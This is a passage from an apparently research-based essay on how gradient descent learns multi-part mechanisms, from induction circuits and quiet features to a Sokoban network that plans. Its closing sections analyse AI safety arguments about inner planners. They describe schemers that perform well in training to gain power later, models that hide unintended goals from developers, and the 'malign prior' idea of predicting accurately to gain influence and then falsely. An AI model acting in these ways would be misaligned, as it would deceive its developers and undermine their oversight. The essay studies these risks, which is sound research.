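Learning this solution from 16-hop examples alone is much harder. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner relying on averages over examples must either request a number of averages that grows like $N$ to a power proportional to $k$, or request averages so precise that estimating them takes a number of examples that grows the same way. Doubling $k$ roughly squares that number. Yet a number of examples roughly proportional to $Nk$ contains enough information to determine the hidden tables.

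With easier examples, training requirements no longer grow exponentially. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn the task if training starts with single hops and doubles the number of hops at each stage. The number of examples their proof requires grows as $k^4 N^6$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling $k$ multiplies it by about 16.

The same result holds when the model trains on all the difficulties mixed together from the start, because the layers still learn in order. An untrained layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions and returns the same average everywhere. The layers above it then can't distinguish one position from another, so their gradient is zero. Only the lowest untrained layer has a useful gradient, which comes from the examples it can already help to solve. In the earlier proofs about induction, an untrained first head still produced useful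 output, because it could attend only to earlier positions.

In the proofs, the copying step is built in and each number of hops has its own output matrix, both of which make learning easier. A more standard transformer, trained with Adam on 100,000 examples, learned four-fold composition from a mixture of one-, two- and four-fold examples but failed when it saw only four-fold ones. Longer training might still have worked, but the failure is consistent with the theory that easier examples help.

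### Three circuits in succession

Training can also reward a partial solution that does the same task less accurately. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention model, followed by an MLP classifier, to label an item after seeing four labelled examples. They used 64 items, 32 labels and three possible tasks, each with its own assignment of labels to items. The item to be labelled never appeared among the examples, so the model could not copy the answer. It had to infer which task was in use and recall the item's label for that task.

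Accuracy rose in three stages, with a different attention pattern in each.

| Stage | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query attends to itself | The query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | The query attends to the labels in the context | The query attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to the item before it | The query attends to the labels | 100% |

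In the first stage, the model ignores the examples and chooses among the query item's labels from the three tasks. In the second, it uses the labels in the context but does not connect them to their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain how this can help in a simpler version with two tasks, where no two items share a label within a task. If one of the query's two possible labels appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be right. With nine items and four examples, this would happen half the time, raising accuracy from 50 to 75 percent.

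Each stage improves the model's predictions, but the first layer changes what it does between stages instead of simply adding to the earlier circuit. It attends to the query itself, then to the labels, and finally joins labels to items. Some of the learned associations between items and labels may carry over, but the experiment did not test whether the early circuits speed up the formation of the last one. The Markov chain experiments showed that a useful partial solution can even delay a better one by training a layer to do the wrong job.

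In models with several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, although individual heads still changed abruptly. Separate stages also appeared in the 4-gram task that Varre and colleagues studied, where changes in the network's structure coincided with drops in its loss.

### Intermediate results that form before the loss falls

So far, the easy routes have all depended on partial mechanisms that improve some prediction. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an apparent exception. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition, multiplication and breadth-first search (which explores a network outwards from a starting point), and computed the loss only on the answer. Across 18,544 runs with different sizes, settings and amounts of computation, six of the tasks showed a clear phase change in the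 best loss achieved.

To look for progress while the task loss was flat, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from the residual stream. The probes targeted intermediate results of the standard algorithms, such as the carry bit in addition or the queue of places still to visit in breadth-first search. They could predict several of these well before the loss fell, and much more accurately than probes on networks with random weights. The researchers call these results quiet features.

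They then removed the direction that each probe had found and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction.

| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
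| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 places | Queue | −43.6 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

Most of these features clearly matter to the models that use them. But Naidu and colleagues' longer 2025 version reports that the addition models in this test had a loss close to zero, so they had already learned the task. The test shows that a trained model relies on the carry, but it does not rule out that the carry also helped predictions during the plateau. The longer version also reports that some features appeared at the same time even though the standard algorithm computes one from the other, so models do not always learn the parts of an algorithm in the order a programmer would write them.

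Gopalani and Hu (2025, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*) found that in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, attention moved towards the right pattern before the loss dropped. Intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted. The models often had a partial solution during the plateau, which suggests that some parts were already useful.

### What could be training the quiet features

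Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because a model with only some of the necessary steps still gets the answer wrong. This would explain why quiet features have no visible effect, but not why gradient descent learns them. If a feature had exactly no effect on the loss, directly or through other parts, it would have no gradient.

The features may have an effect too small to see, like the growing parts in the product model during its plateau. Under gradient flow, a gradient of size $g$ moves the weights at speed $g$ but lowers the loss only at rate $g^2$. If $g$ is 0.01, the weights can move a distance of 0.5 in 50 time units while the loss falls by 0.005.

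Addition shows where such a small effect could come from. Each bit of the sum is the parity of two input bits and a carry, so knowing the carry alone doesn't help predict it. But the carry into the second position is 1 only a quarter of the time, so a model that ignores it and uses just the two input bits can get the second bit of the sum right 75 percent of the time. The same method gets the third bit right 62.5 percent of the time, and its advantage over guessing keeps shrinking at later positions. This advantage could lead the model to learn the early positions first, as Naidu and colleagues observed, but it would hardly affect the average loss over a long answer.

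The probes may also detect the carry before the model computes it. By the time the model needs a carry, it has read the two input bits and the output bit from the previous position. The carry is the majority of the two input bits and the inverse of that output bit, which a linear probe can compute on its own. A model that had only gathered these three bits in one place would therefore pass the test without computing the carry. Comparing it with a random network would not reveal this, because untrained heads mix information from many positions.

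Small parts may also find the right direction before they grow. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks that start with very small weights. If a neuron's weights have length $r$, their direction changes at a rate proportional to $r^{\kappa-2}$ and their length at a rate proportional to $r^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is at least 2 and depends on the task. When $r$ is 0.01, the direction changes about a hundred times faster than the length. The neuron can therefore line up with a useful feature while its output is still too small to affect the loss, though a probe could detect the feature by scaling it up. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) reports a similar effect, which it calls silent alignment. In both cases, the direction comes from the network's remaining errors, so the part is learning something that would lower the loss.

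A feature can also be useless at the position where the model computes it but useful elsewhere. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split the gradient that trains a feature at one position into three sources: the next prediction at that position, later predictions that use the feature, and predictions elsewhere that train the same weights. They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that did not affect the next legal moves, the 95 percent interval for the immediate prediction's contribution was −4.7 to 2.7, which includes zero. The intervals were 0.6 to 3.1 for later predictions and 2.9 to 9.9 for shared weights.

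Rofin and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on a task that requires something close to an induction circuit. When they blocked the gradient from later positions to earlier ones, the model could not learn the task. A previous-token head depends on this gradient to learn to write information about the previous token when that information doesn't help with the prediction at the current position. Applying the same method to the addition models would show which predictions train the carry.

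The optimiser can make the loss an even less reliable sign of learning. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied a version of the optimiser Muon whose step length does not shrink when the gradient does. In all 33 configurations of a small network learning to imitate another, the loss settled into oscillating for thousands of steps. Meanwhile, the learned features were already aligned with the right inputs or continued to align with them, sometimes while the average loss rose. Large steps kept overshooting in a few directions, which kept the loss high while slower improvements continued in others. Naidu and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so this result does not establish that the same thing happened in their models.

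The argument that some parts form without any benefit is therefore weak. But quiet features show that the benefit can be too small to notice, can occur at another position, or can depend on other parts that are only partly formed.

### The largest step matters more than the number of parts

In the product model, a mechanism forms much faster when some of its parts are useful before the rest are present. If six parts start at 0.01 and help only when all are present, the waiting-time formula gives a delay of about 25 million time units. If the same six parts form three pairs, and each pair is useful by itself, learning the pairs one after another takes about 16 time units. A mechanism with many parts can therefore be easy to learn, provided that no stage requires many new parts at once.

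Training data can supply these stages even when the final task does not. In the composition experiments, the model could not start learning from four-fold examples alone, but it could from one-fold and two-fold examples, and the examples did not have to appear in order. Ordinary text probably contains short versions of many long patterns. It is less clear how common the easy versions must be, because the proof for mixed data gives every difficulty equal weight.

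The easy versions must also teach the model something it can use on the harder task. Composition meets this condition well because each layer uses the results of the layer below twice, so doubling the number of hops requires only one new layer. If an unrelated shortcut solved the easy examples, the model could learn it without building anything useful for the harder ones.

Training can find some mechanisms without any of this help if they have few parts. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained found four relevant bits among 30, although no smaller set was informative. But under the leap conjecture, each additional input that must be found at the same time multiplies the number of training steps by $d$, the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, finding one more would take 100 times as many steps.

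## What this implies for gradient descent assembling an inner planner

Some people who work on AI safety fear that training a network only to predict could produce an inner planner with its own goals. Such a planner would need a world model that predicts where options lead, a goal for ranking the outcomes, a search that proposes and compares options, and a link from the winning option to the network's output. One reply to this fear is that none of these parts lowers the loss without the others, so gradient descent could never assemble them step by step.

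### From an idealised predictor to a trained network

The fear comes partly from an argument about an idealised predictor that no computer could run. It weights every program that could have produced the data so far by about $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so the shortest programs count most. This weighting is called the universal prior. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that someone is relying on the universal prior, predict accurately to gain influence over it, and then predict falsely when that served their goals. Later writers call the prior "malign" for this reason.

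The idealised predictor compares complete programs, so it does not matter how hard any of them would be to build in stages. Gradient descent changes a single network in small steps. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction, finding it plausible that the shortest program for a task would run its own search but being less sure about networks that realistic training methods produce. For example, listing every turn through one long maze takes many bits, while a general method for solving mazes is short. The shortest program might therefore be a maze solver even if there was only one maze to learn from, but gradient descent would still have to reach that solver through a series of small changes.

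### The objection and the replies to it

Hubinger and colleagues also give an early statement of the step-by-step objection, under the heading of reachability. Gradient descent finds a network only if performance improves more or less steadily along some path to it. A search algorithm is complex enough that much of it may have to be present before performance improves at all. They treat this as one of several considerations, and some of the others favour planners.

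One of these is the variety of situations a network faces. In their toy model, training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, and there are $N$ situations that each require a different policy. Training has to spread its work on ready-made responses over all $N$ situations, while a network that searches for itself can apply its whole search to the situation at hand. If a network capable of $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$ bits to train, the total applied to each situation is

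$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

More internal search is worthwhile as long as $f'(x) < N$. If another bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training, it is worth having once there are more than 1,000 situations. But this assumes that training can add search in small amounts. If the first useful bit requires most of a planner, $f$ jumps at the start, and gradient descent has no slope to follow across the jump. A greater variety of situations makes a finished planner more valuable, but it doesn't mean gradient descent can reach one.

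In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a related problem about goals, which is whether training could produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose a model pursues a short-term goal, and would earn more reward if a longer-term goal gave it a reason to perform well in training. Gradient descent can give the model that longer-term goal only if tiny steps towards it already raise the reward. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment to the man's synapses would make him devote himself to the distant future.

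The change is harder still if training must also build new machinery for strategic reasoning. Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection to one route to scheming, but not a decisive one. He argues that intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with so many dimensions are unreliable, as with the claim that eyes cannot evolve. He also describes an easier route, in which some of the machinery forms for another reason and training then expands its role because it already helps.

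Few writers on either side bring up induction heads, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote before anyone had described the circuit. One exception is the essay *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*. Grokking happens when a network first memorises its training examples and starts to generalise only much later. According to the essay, a small planner could first take over the few situations in which it reproduces the memorised behaviour. Doing so would make the network simpler if

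$$C(\text{memorised behaviour}) > C(\text{planner}) + C(\text{when to use it}),$$

where $C$ stands for complexity. A better planner would match the memorised behaviour in more situations and take over more of them.

This account explains how a planner could spread but not how the first one forms, because the inequality includes the resources a working planner needs and so applies only once one exists. A commenter on the essay also doubted that grokking supplies the mechanism, because the experiments differ too much from how language models are trained. The commenter thought grokking pointed to something more general, that simple solutions often exist but need many components to work together, which is again the problem of co-dependent parts. The inference from induction heads to planners therefore still needs testing.

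### What the induction circuit refutes

Nanda's random-token test showed that the induction circuit is a counterexample to the claim that a part which is useless alone cannot form. Anyone who argues that gradient descent can't assemble an inner planner because its parts are useless alone has to explain how a planner differs from the induction circuit.

The objection could still hold in a quantitative form. The gradient towards a planner might be so weak that training would take impossibly long, as it would for a large sparse parity, or weight decay might shrink the parts faster than the gradient strengthens them.

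There is also a selection effect. Researchers know about the induction circuit because it formed and left a visible bump in the loss. A useful mechanism that gradient descent failed to build would leave no trace, so researchers cannot tell from the known circuits how often this happens.

### Five differences between a planner and an induction circuit

The induction circuit has about three parts that depend on each other. A planner probably has more, because search alone involves proposing options, keeping track of them and dropping the bad ones. The important number is how many parts have to form at the same time, which depends partly on the architecture. A network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers has to learn each round of search separately, while a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, can learn one round and reuse it. A language model that writes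 out its reasoning also reuses its weights at every token.

The faint initial version of a planner is probably also weaker than that of an induction head. Copying can start because the average of the context contains the right answer, but that average will rarely contain the outcome of an option nobody has tried. Still, a planner does not have to start from random weights. By the time planning could help a language model, the model has already learned a good deal about causes and effects, which the first crude planner could use.

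Repetition is common in text, while tokens that only a planner could predict are presumably much rarer. Under plain gradient descent, a mechanism that helps in a fraction $q$ of cases takes $1/q$ times as long to form as one that helps in every case. The table applies this to the product model with four parts, where each missing part starts at strength 0.01 and each finished part is at full strength.

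| Parts already finished | Wait if planning always helps | Wait if it helps in one case in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 50 million |
| World model | 100 | 1 million |
| World model and link to output | 5.3 | 53,000 |

Weight decay sharpens the contrast. If the planner helps in one case in 10,000, four weak parts shrink to zero at decay rates above about $10^{-8}$, while the last two parts can withstand a rate of almost $10^{-4}$. Adam would change these numbers greatly, but the comparison shows how much the outcome depends on which parts the network already has. Developers can also make the planner useful more often by training on tasks that require planning.

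Planners also compete with heuristics that need less computation. *clarifying mesa optimization* includes the suggestion that a general language model playing chess relies mostly on refined heuristics, some of which contain small pieces of optimisation. *inner search processes are not compute efficient* argues that search uses too much computation. Hubinger and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on what training penalises, because pressure for short descriptions favours search, while pressure for fast computation favours heuristics. Heuristics could delay a planner, as a simpler solution seemed to delay a better one in the Markov chain task that Edelman and colleagues studied. However, heuristics fix fewer errors when most situations are new, and a heuristic that contains a piece of search might later become part of a planner.

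The last difference, whether the parts have other uses, favours planners more than the other four do. A world model helps predict almost any text about events. Much text also comes from people pursuing goals. To predict the next move in a chess game, for example, it helps to work out what a strong player would do, which means considering moves, foreseeing replies and ranking the results. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about human planning could reuse that machinery to plan for itself. If so, training on prediction could strengthen most of the parts separately, leaving only a few connections between them to form.

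Even so, reusing the machinery might take more than a few connections. A network may predict that someone will take an umbrella just by associating rain with umbrellas, without comparing options. It could also learn fragments of planning for chess, travel and shopping that represent information in incompatible ways, so that no general planner could use them all. The mismatch between separately trained layers in the clamping experiments was a small example of this.

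### A Sokoban network that learned to plan

A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a test case for these arguments. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 area but cannot pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. It had no built-in world model or search procedure. It is recurrent and applies its three layers three times before each move.

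Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked.

The routes also affected what the network did. When the team edited the network's internal state to favour a longer route for a box, it took that route in 56 to 81 percent of tests, depending on the layer. Edits to the player's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of tests, and edits in random directions succeeded in 4 to 34 percent.

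The network also planned further ahead when it had extra steps of computation before its first move. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box onto its target blocked a corridor that the player needed to enter. With a corridor of length 2, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra steps, but with a corridor of length 14, it needed three.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a separately trained network of the same design. They too found a plan that controlled the network's moves, but no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not perform explicit search. A stricter definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective, and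 this network may not meet it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found most of the planning mechanism in a later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They traced the network's plans to sets of values that they call path channels. Each channel has a direction and one value per square, and a high value means a box on that square will go in that direction. The channels are connected by kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square.

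| Part of a planner | What does the job in the Sokoban network |
|---|---|
| World model | Kernels that extend a planned route by one square, with negative values that stop it at obstacles |
| Goal | Kernels that start routes at the targets and work backwards |
| Search | Extending routes from both ends, pruning blocked ones, and letting stronger routes suppress conflicting ones |
| Link to output | Channels that pick out the next move from the plan |

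Some of these jobs share weights. When a route reaches an obstacle, the kernels that extended it also carry the obstacle's negative value back along the route, which erases the last few moves and lets another route take over. A list of a planner's jobs can therefore overstate how many parts training must build. The kernels also work on much larger boards. After the team made them 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls.

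There is less evidence about how the planner formed. Bush and colleagues saved a snapshot of their network every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. The probes could read most of the plan information early in that period. Across the snapshots, the better the probes worked, the more extra levels the network solved when given five extra steps to think. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the benefit from extra thinking had appeared within 70 million training steps.

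These measurements show roughly when planning appeared, but not whether the kernels, the pruning or the link to the output formed first. The correlation in the study by Bush and colleagues also does not show that the plan representations caused the improvement, since many abilities improve together early in training.

The game offers an easy starting point. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, the network earned one point for each box it placed on a target and ten for finishing the level, so it could earn reward with almost no planning by pushing a box onto a neighbouring target. Extending routes by one square would then bring more distant boxes within reach, and because the kernel is the same at every square and in every round, one improvement would help with routes of many lengths. The planner could therefore develop in small steps that each increase reward, which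 would make it easier for gradient descent to learn. Researchers could test this with the clamping method by supplying finished extension kernels or a finished link to the output from the start and checking whether the other parts form sooner.

The Sokoban network shows that gradient descent can assemble a planner. But it had unusual advantages. Planning helped in a large share of its training levels, its layout matched the board, and it could plan far ahead by repeating a simple local rule. A network that learns only to predict text has no such layout, and planning probably helps it much less often. Bush and colleagues also reported signs of planning in other networks and in a version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

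### What the planner would aim at

Training could build planning machinery without giving it a goal of its own. Modelling the goals of people in a document helps a model predict the text, and those goals change from one document to the next. Choosing a prediction for its effect on the world doesn't help the model in training, because the training text is already written. Carlsmith points out that training also rewards transformers for computing things that help with later tokens as well as the next one, but this rewards preparing for later text, not influencing it.

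The "malign" scenario faces a serious difficulty in a trained network. A planner that predicted well only to serve a private goal would have to make the same predictions as an ordinary predictor and also work out why doing so served its goal. This extra reasoning would use capacity without lowering the loss. A private goal could still appear as a side effect of something useful, but prediction training would not reward it directly, and weight decay would tend to remove it.

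In reinforcement learning, outputs have consequences that affect the reward, so pursuing some goal does increase the reward. But training may not determine which goal the network learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would get the same reward either way until it encountered a blue door.

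The same can happen with a goal's time horizon. Carlsmith describes a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes and learns the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. The unintended goal in both examples needs no gradient of its own, because it forms as part of a goal that already earns reward. Training does work against the longer-term goal when that goal makes the model give up immediate reward. Developers can deliberately create such situations, though this works less well once a model understands training well enough to hide its goal.

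How easily a planner could acquire a new goal also depends on how separate the goal is from the planning machinery. In the Sokoban network, the goal seems to be built into the kernels that start routes at targets, so changing the goal would mean changing the machinery. A network that predicts many kinds of people would benefit from keeping them separate, because it might have to plan as a chess player in one text and as a burglar in the next. If its planner could take any goal, giving the network a goal of its own might require only a small change. Carlsmith doubts that the separation would be so clean, since it does not seem to be in humans.
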